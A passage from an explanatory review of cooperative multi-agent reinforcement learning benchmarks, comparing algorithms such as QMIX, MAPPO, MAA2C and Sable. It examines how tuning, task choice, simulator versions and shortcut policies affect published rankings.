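| Entombed Cooperative | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 11.1 | 6.5 |
| Overcooked, cramped room | 0.0 | 86.7 | 286.8 | 280.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 186.7 | 280.0 |
| Overcooked, separate areas | 300.0 | 0.0 | 487.8 | 0.3 | 160.1 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 1.6 |

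In Cooperative Pong, two paddles earn about 200 between them if they keep the ball in play for all 900 steps. QMIX, QPLEX, CDS and MAT-DEC reach or come close to this score. MAPPO scores 13 and MAA2C scores slightly below zero.

The number of updates may explain the gap. The PettingZoo tasks had only 5 million training steps, and QMIX updates its networks more often than MAPPO and MAA2C. MAT-DEC makes 15 passes over each batch, compared with MAPPO's four, and it is the only on-policy method that mastered the game. If so, MAPPO might do much better with more steps or more passes.

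The result is the opposite in Overcooked, where MAA2C ranked first in both kitchens in the table. In the kitchen where the cooks work in separate areas, MAA2C delivered about 24 soups per episode and MAPPO almost none, although their settings differ mainly in the clipping and the extra passes. No algorithm learned the third layout, a ring-shaped corridor, where the best average was less than one soup in 100 episodes.

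Papadopoulos and colleagues also checked whether their pretrained image network limited the agents' performance. For this check, they used only MAA2C on Pistonball and replaced the pretrained network with one that learned from scratch. The return fell from 991 to 847, memory use rose from 7 to 34 gigabytes, and training time rose from under five days to 16.

### Signs of fewer than five runs

Papadopoulos and colleagues say that they used five seeds and 75% confidence intervals, but some of their results look like averages of fewer runs. A soup in Overcooked is worth 20 points, so an average over 100 test episodes must be a multiple of 0.2, and an average over five such results must be a multiple of 0.04. QPLEX's score in the cramped room is 86.67, which is not a multiple of 0.04. It matches the average of three runs that scored 260, 0 and 0, and the standard deviation of those scores, 122.57,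 is exactly the margin that the paper prints.

Other results are also consistent with some runs scoring well and others scoring zero. QMIX's score of 300 ± 300 in the kitchen with separate areas fits one run of 600 and one of 0. MAT-DEC's 6.00 ± 8.49 on *tiny-2ag-hard* fits one run with 18 deliveries and two with none, and its 27.85 ± 19.71 on *tiny-4ag-hard* fits two runs with about 42 deliveries and one with none. MAT-DEC may therefore be excellent at warehouse tasks but sometimes fail to start learning, and two or three runs are far too few to estimate how often that happens.

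### Which algorithms were the most consistent?

Papadopoulos and colleagues name QPLEX, MAPPO, MAA2C and CDS as the most consistent algorithms, but their own averages support only MAA2C and MAPPO. If each of the six suites counts equally, these two rank highest, and HAPPO, MAT-DEC and QMIX all rank above CDS and QPLEX.

These averages appear to put all the tasks in a suite on one scale, so Pistonball, with returns near 990, dominates Cooperative Pong, where returns are at most 200. As a result, QMIX scores 0.40 on the image tasks and MAPPO 0.34, despite the large difference between them in Pong. The next table uses the same task results but applies min-max normalisation to each task separately before averaging within each suite, and omits the Overcooked layout that no algorithm learned.

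| Algorithm | LBF | RWARE | Spread | PettingZoo | Overcooked | Pressure Plate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| MAPPO | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| MAT-DEC | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| CDS | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| HAPPO | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
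| QMIX | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| QPLEX | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| MASER | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| EOI | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| EMC | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| COMA | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

MAA2C and MAPPO still lead, and QPLEX is still seventh. CDS moves up to fourth, but its scores vary widely, from 0.13 in LBF to 0.97 in Spread. MAPPO has the highest minimum score across suites, 0.36, so no algorithm scores above 0.5 in every suite. The differences in the middle of the table are small and would probably change with more runs.

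### Training time

The newer methods also take longer to train. EMC averaged 19 days per RWARE task, compared with nine hours for MAA2C, which delivered more shelves on all three tasks. EMC took almost two weeks in the smallest Overcooked kitchen, and the paper lists no EMC results for the other two. HAPPO took 32 days on Pistonball, compared with four and a half for MAPPO, and scored slightly lower.

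CDS is harder to judge. It delivered 60% more shelves than MAPPO on *tiny-4ag-hard* and about the same number on *small-4ag-hard*, but training took an average of just over three days per warehouse task, about six times as long as MAPPO. In that time, someone could train MAPPO about six times with different settings and keep the best policy.

Newer work has started to target these suites. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (Kontogiannis, Papathanasiou and colleagues, 2025) extends MAA2C with a method called SMPE². Each agent uses its own observation to guess what its teammates observe, and a learned filter drops the details that it can't infer or doesn't need. The agent's policy takes this guess as an extra input, and the agent earns a bonus for reaching situations that produce new guesses. Kontogiannis and colleagues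 report that SMPE² beats leading algorithms in MPE, LBF and RWARE, including on tasks that the 2025 comparison had listed as open challenges. But SMPE² was built on these suites, as EMC and MASER were on StarCraft, so it also needs to be tested on other benchmarks.

### The Multi-Agent Transformer

Another family of algorithms uses sequence models, which choose the team's joint action one agent at a time, as a language model chooses one word at a time. The best known is the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT). Its encoder reads all the agents' observations together and estimates their value. Its decoder then picks an action for the first agent, uses that action as input when picking one for the second, and continues until every agent has an action. MAT therefore never has to compare all the joint actions at once.

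MAT's mathematical basis, which it shares with HAPPO, is the multi-agent advantage decomposition theorem. Daniel, de Kock and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models*, state it in this form:

$$A(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m(\mathbf{o},\, a_1, \dots, a_{m-1},\, a_m).$$

The left side is the advantage of the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ when the team observes $\mathbf{o}$. Each term on the right is the advantage of one agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it. If every agent picks an action with a positive advantage at its turn, the joint action also has a positive advantage.

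The climbing game shows why this helps. When both agents act at random, the average reward is −3.4. If the first agent plays C, the expected reward falls to −6.3, an advantage of −2.9. If the second agent then plays A, the reward is 11, an advantage of 17.3. The two advantages add up to 14.4, the difference between 11 and −3.4.

Because the second agent knows what the first has chosen, it can learn the best reply to each action. These replies give rewards of 6 against A, 7 against B and 11 against C. As long as the first agent still tries C occasionally, it will discover that C is now its best action. Agents that choose simultaneously can't respond to each other's choices, which is why most of the algorithms in the 2021 comparison ended up with lower rewards.

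### Cheaper and longer memory

MAT has two weaknesses. Its attention mechanism computes a weight for every pair of agents, so computation grows with the square of the team size, from 1,024 pairs for 32 agents to over a million for 1,024 agents. MAT also has no memory of earlier time steps.

Daniel and colleagues address the cost with Multi-Agent Mamba (MAM), which replaces attention with a state-space model. This passes through the agents in order and keeps a running summary $h$:

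$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input for the agent at position $t$, $y_t$ is the output, and the matrices depend on the input, so the model can learn what to keep in the summary. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents. The encoder runs through the agents in both directions, so every agent's output reflects the whole team. The decoder runs in one direction, because an agent may use only the choices made before its own.

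Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Performant, Memory Efficient and Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, address both weaknesses with Sable. It replaces attention with retention, which also keeps a running summary but carries it from one time step to the next:

$$h_t = \kappa\, h_{t-1} + K_t^{\top} V_t, \qquad y_t = Q_t h_t.$$

$K_t$, $V_t$ and $Q_t$ are learned transformations of the current inputs, and $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old information fades. If $\kappa$ is 0.9, an observation from 20 steps ago has 12% of its original weight. All agents' observations from the same step fade equally, and the summary resets when an episode ends. Sable trains with PPO's clipped objective.

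### How sequence models compare with MAPPO

MAM matched MAT over 21 tasks in RWARE, LBF and SMAX, with ten seeds per task. SMAX remakes SMAC's StarCraft battles in JAX, and its results aren't directly comparable with SMAC's. On RWARE's tiny warehouse map with two robots, MAM delivered 17.8 shelves, MAT 17.3 and MAPPO 10.6. All three were close on most of the easier LBF and SMAX tasks. In one SMAX battle with ten soldiers per side, MAPPO was clearly ahead with 1.77 points out of 2, compared with 1.64 for MAT and 1.58 for MAM.

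Mahjoub and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 45 tasks, ten seeds and 20 million steps for every algorithm. They tuned each algorithm separately on each task, with 40 trials. The 2021 and 2025 comparisons tuned far less, so poor settings are less likely to have distorted these results. Sable was significantly better than every rival on 34 of the 45 tasks. The table gives interquartile means of normalised returns.

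| Environment | Sable | MAT | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| LBF | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SMAX | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Connector (joining points on a grid without crossing paths) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| MPE Spread, continuous actions | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| MABrax (robots whose joints are separate agents) | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

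Sable's lead is large in RWARE and Spread and small or absent elsewhere. In SMAX, IPPO is 0.01 behind, and the confidence intervals overlap. In MABrax, two off-policy actor-critic methods designed for continuous control, MASAC and HASAC, score about 0.8 and beat all four algorithms in the table. QMIX ran only in SMAX, where it tied with MAPPO. Mahjoub and colleagues left it out of the other discrete environments because it had done badly in earlier studies, so we can't tell from their results whether tuning would have fixed its problems in RWARE.

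The actual returns in RWARE are easier to interpret. In an early version of the results, Sable delivered 23.1 shelves on *tiny-4ag-hard*, MAPPO 15.7, MAT 14.2 and IPPO 6.5. On the hard version of the large map, Sable and MAT delivered between one and two shelves, while MAPPO and IPPO delivered none. Episodes in this version of RWARE end if two robots collide, so its returns can't be compared with those from 2021 or 2025.

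When Mahjoub and colleagues removed Sable's memory of earlier steps, its results in two warehouse tasks fell to about MAT's level. They concluded that Sable's gain came from this memory, not from the switch from attention to retention. That makes sense in RWARE, where a robot sees only a 3-by-3 block and has to remember which shelves it has already checked.

The results for MAT are less certain. They differ between the MAM and Sable studies, although both studies came from InstaDeep and used the company's Mava library. In LBF's *15x15-3p-5f* task, MAT collected 96% of the food and MAPPO 62% in the MAM study, but in the early Sable results MAT collected 77% and MAPPO 80%.

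### What sequence models know when they act

Unlike MAPPO, the sequence models MAT, MAM and Sable need every agent's observation at every step, and most agents also receive the actions that some of their teammates are about to take. Using these models therefore requires a central computer or fast, reliable communication between the agents.

Mahjoub and colleagues acknowledge that each agent has more information at execution than under CTDE, and that this takes more computing time. They argue that the problem is still a Dec-POMDP because the agents' pooled observations don't reveal the full state. For example, two agents in a maze can't see the whole maze between them. That is true, but the standard definition also requires each agent to act only on its own history, which the agents in these models don't do.

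The extra information probably matters most in RWARE, where each robot sees only nine squares but four together can see up to 36. In *15x15-3p-5f*, Sable collected 92% of the food and MAPPO 80%. Pooling observations can't explain that lead, because every agent already sees the whole grid. It must come from something else, such as Sable's memory or the agents' knowledge of one another's actions.

MAT-DEC is a partial test because it keeps MAT's Transformer for training but does not use the shared information during execution. Its results in the 2025 comparison were excellent on some tasks and zero on others. A direct test would run MAT and MAT-DEC on the same tasks with equal tuning.

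### Large teams and recorded data

Sequence models can also handle much larger teams than the usual benchmarks contain. Mahjoub and colleagues built a simple environment called Neom, in which each agent has to take the right position in a repeating pattern. With 1,024 agents, MAT needed more than the graphics processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. IPPO fitted in memory, but its returns rose early and then declined. Sable's return stayed stable at a level equivalent to having about 40 to 50% of the agents in the right position. In LBF with up to 128 agents, Sable narrowly beat MAT.

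*Oryx* (Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2025) adapts Sable to offline learning, in which agents learn from recorded data and can't try new actions. The main danger is overestimating the value of actions that rarely or never appear in the data. Oryx therefore keeps its policy close to the recorded behaviour and gives more weight to recorded actions with a high advantage. It equalled or beat the best earlier results on more than 80% of 65 datasets from SMAC, RWARE and simulated robot tasks.

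Formanek and colleagues also tested which parts of Oryx matter. In a small maze, two agents have to pick different colours, remember their choices, and get past each other to the matching goals. Oryx succeeded in 99% of episodes after training on mixed data. Without memory it succeeded in 58%, and without sequential action choice it never succeeded. The maze was designed to require both abilities, so these results don't show how often other tasks need them.

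Most of the evidence for MAM, Sable and Oryx comes from the company that developed them. The 2026 tests by Lee and colleagues cover only four older algorithms, IQL, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO, on a single battle simulator. MAPPO and IPPO did well in most of its scenarios, and QMIX beat IQL in several, which agrees with the earlier StarCraft results.

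## How much of a ranking comes from tuning, code and the choice of tasks?

Settings borrowed from StarCraft may have lowered the scores of MASER and EMC in the 2025 comparison, and similar doubts apply to many published rankings. Changing the settings, the code or the list of tasks can reverse the order of two algorithms, and many papers leave out the details a reader would need to notice this.

### What published papers report

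Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning, published between 2016 and 2022, and recorded how each ran its experiments. The table shows how many of the papers followed some basic practices.

| Practice | Papers, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Stated the length of training | 65 |
| Stated the number of independent runs | 53 |
| Gave any measure of spread between runs | 49 |
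| Tested on more than one environment | 38 |
| Published the code | 36 |
| Removed parts of a method to see which ones matter | 33 |
| Stated how many episodes each test used | 26 |
| Stated how often tests took place during training | 20 |
| Used a statistical test | 1 |

Of the 75 papers, 26 gave no measure of spread, in some cases because the researchers had trained each algorithm only once. Readers of those papers can't tell whether a lead of five percentage points is larger than the usual difference between two runs of the same algorithm. The full sample covered 150 algorithms, and about 110 of these appeared in only one paper, so no other paper in the sample had checked their results.

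QMIX appeared in 35 papers, so its reported scores can be compared. Gorsane and colleagues found that its win rates on the same SMAC maps differed widely between papers. On *MMM2*, differences in the SMAC version and the length of training explained part of the gap. But even papers that matched on both, and on every other reported detail, had different win rates. Gorsane and colleagues attribute this to unreported details of the code or the testing. Chance probably contributed too, because SMAC papers typically used only about five runs.

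A new algorithm can therefore beat the QMIX scores reported in one paper and fall short of those in another. Careful tuning makes a large difference. Hu and colleagues found that their tuned QMIX matched or beat several of its successors.

Singh and colleagues repeated the survey with 29 papers published between April and December 2022. They say that 33.8% of the older papers and 31% of the newer ones include a measure of spread. Judging by the earlier count, these must be the shares that leave it out, so there was little improvement. A fifth of the newer papers didn't state how they had averaged their results. QMIX's reported scores had become clearly more consistent only on easy SMAC maps, such as *8m*.

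The choice of baselines had also narrowed. MAPPO appeared in only 16% of the newer papers, and COMA, IA2C and MAA2C in none. Leaving out COMA matters little because it performs poorly on most benchmarks. But MAA2C was among the best algorithms in LBF in both 2021 and 2025, so a new method that beats QMIX may still be worse than a much simpler one.

Researchers have since adopted parts of the 2022 protocol. Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested each run's best policy on 320 episodes, as the protocol recommends. They used three seeds instead of the recommended ten, even though four of them had helped write the protocol.

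### Choosing the tasks

SMAC comes with 23 maps, and researchers have added others. Gorsane and colleagues counted 39 maps across the 75 papers, and half of those maps appeared in only one or two papers. Most papers used only a few maps, usually without explaining the choice. Researchers could therefore pick their maps after seeing the results, and readers would have no way to tell.

To show how much the choice of tasks can matter, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the raw data that Samvelyan and colleagues had published from the original SMAC experiments. The data covered five runs each of IQL, COMA, VDN and QMIX on 14 maps. Gorsane and colleagues compared the algorithms by probability of improvement, performance profiles and learning speed. On all 14 maps together, QMIX performed better and learned faster than the other three, as Samvelyan and colleagues had reported.

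They then repeated the analysis, without training anything new, on only six of the maps, two from each of three difficulty levels: *corridor*, *bane_vs_bane*, *6h_vs_8z*, *3s_vs_5z*, *5m_vs_6m* and *2s_vs_1sc*. QMIX's lead over VDN disappeared, and VDN now learned faster. Many published papers use about six maps of mixed difficulty, so this selection would not look suspicious.

A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose one algorithm always beats another on five of the 14 maps, and the two tie on the other nine. Its probability of improvement is

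$$\frac{5 \times 1 + 9 \times 0.5}{14} = 0.68.$$

There are 3,003 ways to choose six of the 14 maps, and 714 of them include at most one of the five decisive maps. In those selections, the probability of improvement falls to 0.58 with one decisive map or 0.50 with none. A researcher who chose six maps at random would therefore unintentionally hide most of the lead about one time in four.

Gorsane and colleagues chose their subset to make a point and don't report how many other subsets would give the same result. Their example shows what can happen, but it isn't evidence that any particular paper selected its maps unfairly.

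Rankings in the large comparisons also depend on the choice of tasks. In the 2021 study by Papoudakis and colleagues, MAA2C was best or level with the best on more tasks than any other algorithm, excluding the matrix games. If the seven LBF tasks are also excluded, MAPPO leads with 8 tasks to MAA2C's 6, and IA2C falls from second place to a tie for fourth. The 2025 ranking changes similarly without Overcooked. The table averages the normalised scores from the previous section, giving each suite equal weight.

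| Algorithm | All six suites | Without Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| MAPPO | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| MAT-DEC | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| CDS | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| HAPPO | 0.54 | 0.62 |

MAA2C's first place depends on two Overcooked kitchens, while MAPPO comes second either way.

### Opposite results in the same warehouse

A small study from December 2025 seems to contradict the 2021 RWARE results. Allman, Thang and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Warehouse Automation* that QMIX clearly beat IPPO on the tiny map with two robots. They wrote the report for a university course and state that it is not a formal research publication. The conflict is still worth examining because both groups used the EPyMARL library and most of the likely causes can be identified.

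| | Papoudakis and colleagues | Allman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tiny 2p | *tiny-2ag-v2* |
| IPPO's return | 20.22 | 0.13 (standard), 0.38 (modified) |
| QMIX's return | 0.14 | 3.25 |
| IPPO's training steps | 40 million | 20 million (standard), 5 million (modified) |
| QMIX's training steps | 4 million | 20 million |
| Steps per episode | 500 | 100 for QMIX |

**Episode length.** Part of the conflict comes from counting deliveries over episodes of different lengths. According to *Week 2 Deliverable*, the project's log of the QMIX experiments, the team used episodes of 100 steps instead of the default 500. IPPO's 20.22 deliveries in 500 steps come to about 4 per 100 steps, so QMIX's 3.25 is not far behind. The conversion is rough, because a short episode can end while a robot is still carrying a shelf. Episode length can't explain IPPO's low return of 0.13, though. Even if the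 IPPO runs also used 100-step episodes, that would be only 0.65 deliveries in 500 steps.

**QMIX's settings.** The log describes three QMIX runs:

| Setting | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| Steps over which random actions decrease | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5 million |
| Final share of random actions | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Batch size | 32 | 128 | 256 |
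| Replay buffer size | 5,000 | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Return | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.25 |

Allman and colleagues consider the longer exploration period critical. This fits the other evidence that Q-learning methods explore too little in RWARE, but every setting in the table changed between the second run and the third, so we can't tell which change mattered. Longer training alone is probably not enough, since QMIX with default settings still failed on the hard version of this task after Papadopoulos and colleagues trained it for 40 million steps.

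Papoudakis and colleagues tuned QMIX on the tiny map with four robots, but its final return there was only 0.30. If every combination of settings in a search scores close to zero, the differences between them are mostly luck, so the search can't find the settings that would work.

Allman and colleagues trained standard IPPO for half as many steps as it had in 2021. The shorter training alone is unlikely to explain its return of 0.13. In early results from the Sable study, four robots trained with IPPO delivered 6.5 shelves on a harder task after 20 million steps.

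The settings are a more likely cause. Allman's *Warehouse RL Week 2* describes standard IPPO with a bonus for random behaviour three times as large as the default. When rewards are rare, this bonus could keep the policy close to random. That would fit the results, since random actions earned 0.05.

The modified version was the team's own program. Its policy was first trained to imitate recorded examples (behavioural cloning), and each robot committed to every action for four steps. If this means repeating the action, the method is a poor fit for RWARE, because a robot that turns left four times ends up facing the way it started. The modified version was also trained for only a quarter as many steps as QMIX. The 8.5-fold advantage that Allman and colleagues report for QMIX comes from this comparison, so it doesn't support their conclusion that value decomposition is better than independent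 learning.

**Simulator and library versions.** The task name in the 2025 study ends in *v2*. uoe-agents' *A multi-agent reinforcement learning environment*, the original guide to RWARE, lists all tasks as *v1* and says the number will rise with changes or bug fixes. Allman also describes the map as an 8-by-8 grid with four packages, whereas the standard tiny map has 10 by 11 squares and two open requests for two robots. This could be a mistake in the description or a real difference in the task.

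The EPyMARL library has also changed. Earlier versions added all the agents' rewards together, and the major update announced in *EPyMARL 2.0* adds support for individual rewards. If one study reported the team's total and another the average per robot, their scores for two robots would differ by a factor of two, which is too small to explain the difference of more than 150 times between IPPO's two scores.

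The log contains only one run with QMIX's final settings, whereas the 2021 return for IPPO is an average over five seeds, with a 95% interval of ±1.76.

Another reason for caution about the 2025 result comes from the team's work with QMIX in a warehouse built with the Unity game engine. The team reported a return of 238.6 there as evidence that the robots had learned to coordinate. But *MARL Warehouse Robots* (Allman, Thang and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the same project, reports that the Unity agents earned only 0.21 when they always took their preferred action, and between 191 and 253 when 10% of their actions were random. The random moves may have freed robots that were stuck, but a policy that needs them has not learned the task well. Testing QMIX in RWARE with and without random actions would show whether its result there also depends on them.

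Together, the two studies show that IPPO can learn this task reliably and that QMIX can probably learn it with suitable settings. IPPO's low score in 2025 therefore came from a setup that failed, and QMIX's low score in 2021 may have too. Neither study shows which algorithm is better given the same number of steps and equally careful tuning. To find out, researchers would need to run both on one version of the task, with the same episode length and at least ten seeds.

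### Different tasks with the same name

Jumanji, a collection of environments written in JAX, includes a faster version of RWARE. The two versions use similar task names, but a collision between robots ends the episode in Jumanji's version, while the original simulator lets one robot through and continues the episode. Hidaoui and colleagues still used this rule in 2026.

Ending the episode when robots collide makes rewards much harder to find early in training. Suppose robots that move at random collide on 1% of steps. Episodes with a 500-step limit then last about 100 steps on average, and fewer than one in 100 reach the limit. If the robots learn to collide on only 0.1% of steps, the average rises to about 390. Adding robots makes collisions more likely, so larger teams lose more of each episode.

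Mava's *Differences in performance using Jumanji's version of RWARE* explains that this rule seemed to make the task harder. Agents easily settled into behaviour that never let an episode run to its full length. Mava's developers also ran IPPO and MAPPO on three tasks with the rule switched off, but robots could then occupy the same square, so this version still differed from the original.

The collision rule might change the ranking as well as the scores. Unlike MAPPO's agents, most agents in the Multi-Agent Transformer and Sable receive some of their teammates' next actions as input, which should help them avoid collisions. Part of the sequence models' lead in RWARE could therefore come from Jumanji's rule. A comparison on the original simulator would test this.

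Tasks can differ even within one simulator. In an example from the original RWARE guide, a user creates *tiny-2ag-v1* with a sensor range of 3 and six open requests. Each robot then sees a 7-by-7 block instead of a 3-by-3 one, and there are three times as many shelves to find. The task name stays the same, so a reader would know about the change only if the researchers reported it.

Algorithm names are also imprecise. Gorsane and colleagues had to merge different names for the same algorithm before counting. IQL, for example, appears in some papers as DQN or MADQN. One name can refer to different programs, as with the two versions of IPPO in the 2025 warehouse study.

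### What to check before believing a ranking

The scores of the older algorithms are a good first check on a ranking. If a paper reports a much lower score for QMIX or MAPPO than other studies do on the same task, the new method may have beaten a badly configured version. A score close to that of random actions is a particular warning sign, because it usually means that training never got started. Such a score is little evidence of how good the algorithm is once it works.

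Scores are comparable only if the tasks are the same, including the simulator's version, the episode length and any other task settings. A ranking can also depend on how many combinations of settings the researchers tried for each algorithm, and whether they found any that worked. If the training curves show that an algorithm was still improving when training stopped, a longer run could change its rank.

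When a paper reports an average over many tasks, readers can recalculate it without one environment, as in the table above. If the top-ranked algorithm changes, the individual results are more informative than the overall ranking. Readers can also check whether the paper used every task in a standard set and, if not, whether the researchers explain their choice.

Agreement between research groups is stronger evidence if they used different code. MAPPO has learned to deliver shelves in RWARE in both EPyMARL and Mava, which were developed separately. The two large comparisons in which QMIX failed in RWARE both used EPyMARL or code derived from it, so their results are not fully independent.

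## Do the benchmarks test what they were built to test?

Researchers care about winning simulated battles or moving simulated shelves because these tasks are meant to represent a harder problem, coordination under partial observability. But a task can fit the Dec-POMDP model and still be easy to solve without such coordination, and a high return is then poor evidence that the agents can coordinate under partial observability.

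### Winning StarCraft battles without looking

On the original SMAC maps, every battle starts with the same armies in much the same places, against the same scripted opponent. If a task contains no randomness, a team can play perfectly from a fixed list of actions, one for each agent at each step. Such a policy is called open-loop, as opposed to a closed-loop policy, which responds to observations.

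In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how well an open-loop policy could perform. They trained MAPPO agents that received only their own identity and the current timestep, and compared them with agents that also received the usual observations. Both versions used three seeds and a critic that received the full state during training. They also tried an open-loop version of QMIX on the maps that open-loop MAPPO didn't completely solve.

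On *2s3z*, *3s5z*, *1c3s5z* and *bane_vs_bane*, the open-loop MAPPO agents did as well as MAPPO agents that received observations. On *8m_vs_9m* and *27m_vs_30m*, they did clearly worse but still had high win rates. Open-loop QMIX also performed well on *MMM2* and on *2c_vs_64zg*, where open-loop MAPPO had learned nothing. Neither algorithm learned a good open-loop policy on *corridor*, *6h_vs_8z*, *5m_vs_6m* or *3s5z_vs_3s6z*.

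The open-loop MAPPO agents in this experiment still received SMAC's list of the actions each agent can currently take, including attacks on enemies within range. They could therefore follow a roughly fixed plan and use the list to correct small errors.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Ellis and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the team values of a finished QMIX policy while hiding every feature of the state and observations. The network's typical error peaked at about 15% of the average value and was 5 to 10% for most of the battle. The trained team's battles were so alike that the step number nearly determined how well the team was doing.

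These results make success on the easier maps much less informative, but they cast less doubt on comparisons on the hardest maps. The three maps on which IPPO clearly beat QMIX in 2020 are all among the four that open-loop policies couldn't learn.

### A less predictable version

Before each episode, SMACv2 draws every soldier's type at random from three types belonging to one of StarCraft's races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) and randomises the starting positions. In some battles the two armies mirror each other across the map, and in others the team starts in the middle with enemies along the four diagonals. Soldiers see and shoot as far as their type does in the real game, instead of all having the same ranges, although the shooting range is never below 2.

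Each of the three races has five tasks: even battles with 5, 10 or 20 soldiers a side, and two battles in which the team is outnumbered, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. Ellis and colleagues trained four algorithms and an open-loop policy on all 15 tasks, with three seeds and 10 million steps. The open-loop policy failed on every task. The four algorithms won roughly half of the even battles and very few of the 20-against-23 battles.

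QMIX generally did better than MAPPO, the reverse of what Yu and colleagues had found on the original maps. It was far ahead in two Protoss battles, 20 against 20 and 10 against 11. Elsewhere the final results were similar, but QMIX needed fewer steps to reach them. QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps. IPPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, so MAPPO's centralised critic seems to have added little.

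There are two reasons to be cautious about MAPPO's fall. The algorithm was still improving on several of the larger maps when training stopped, and Ellis and colleagues left out the changes to the observations and the critic's input that Yu and colleagues had recommended. The critic's input had made a large difference on the hard SMAC maps.

MAPPO is ahead again in a later paper, *MAGIC* (2026), which introduces a new algorithm. It reports win rates of 47.5% for MAPPO and 36.8% for QMIX in the Protoss five-against-five battle, with five seeds. This result covers only one map, and the baselines may have underperformed. On the original *corridor* map, MAPPO won 54.8% of its battles in the same study, compared with 100% in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. It is therefore still unclear whether QMIX or MAPPO performs better on SMACv2.

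Agents depend on one another's information only when one sees something that matters to a teammate's decision and that the teammate can't see or work out. Ellis and colleagues call this meaningful partial observability. Randomness alone doesn't create it, so they built a harder variant of SMACv2 to ensure it. When an agent first spots an enemy, each teammate has a probability $p$ of being able to see that enemy for the rest of the battle. The variant also lets agents try to attack enemies that are out of range, because restricting attacks to enemies within range would reveal the hidden ones. With six soldiers against five and $p=1$, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the tasks. With $p=0$ they struggled to reach even modest win rates, and $p=0.5$ was hardly easier.

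### Conventions instead of observations

Agents that train together can also learn to do without observations by settling into fixed habits. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, built a small game to show this. At each step, four agents each choose an action and predict what the other three are choosing. The team's reward depends on how many predictions are right. Each agent sees only what its two neighbours did on the previous step.

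IPPO was trained with recurrent and feed-forward policies, and again with "blind" agents that received no observations. The first row of the table gives the scores after training, and the second gives the scores when two of the four agents were replaced with partners that follow a fixed routine.

| Partners | Recurrent | Feed-forward | Recurrent, blind | Feed-forward, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
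| Trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the others because each agent had settled into a pattern of actions that its teammates had learned to expect. With unfamiliar partners, the sighted agents' performance dropped as much as the blind agents' did, so they had evidently relied on such patterns too.

Tessera and colleagues showed that the algorithm was capable of more by training new agents alongside the two fixed partners from the start. Each partner cycled through actions, repeating each one for a set number of steps, and began every episode at a random point in the cycle. Recurrent agents learned to identify and predict the cycles. Feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents couldn't predict them.

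Tessera and colleagues blame benchmarks that allow such shortcuts, not the learning algorithms. The game was designed to make a shortcut available, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Relying on a convention also isn't always a fault, since robots that will only ever work with each other lose nothing by it as long as their environment stays predictable. The results are more troubling for anyone who treats a high return as proof that agents have learned to reason about one another.

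MABrax, a published suite of simulated-robot tasks, shows signs of the same thing. Blind agents earned non-trivial returns on several of its tasks, without even the step number that the open-loop StarCraft agents received.

### An audit of 37 tasks

The same group then trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 tasks from seven sets in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026). They used feed-forward and recurrent policies with ten seeds, tuned the algorithms' settings for each task, and gave every agent its own network. In the original Overcooked they ran only IPPO, because each cook sees the whole kitchen and a centralised critic would have no extra information.

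They first tested whether memory raises returns. For each seed, they subtracted the feed-forward policy's return from the recurrent policy's. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones by more than chance would explain. If memory had no effect, for example, ten out of ten differences would be positive about one time in a thousand.

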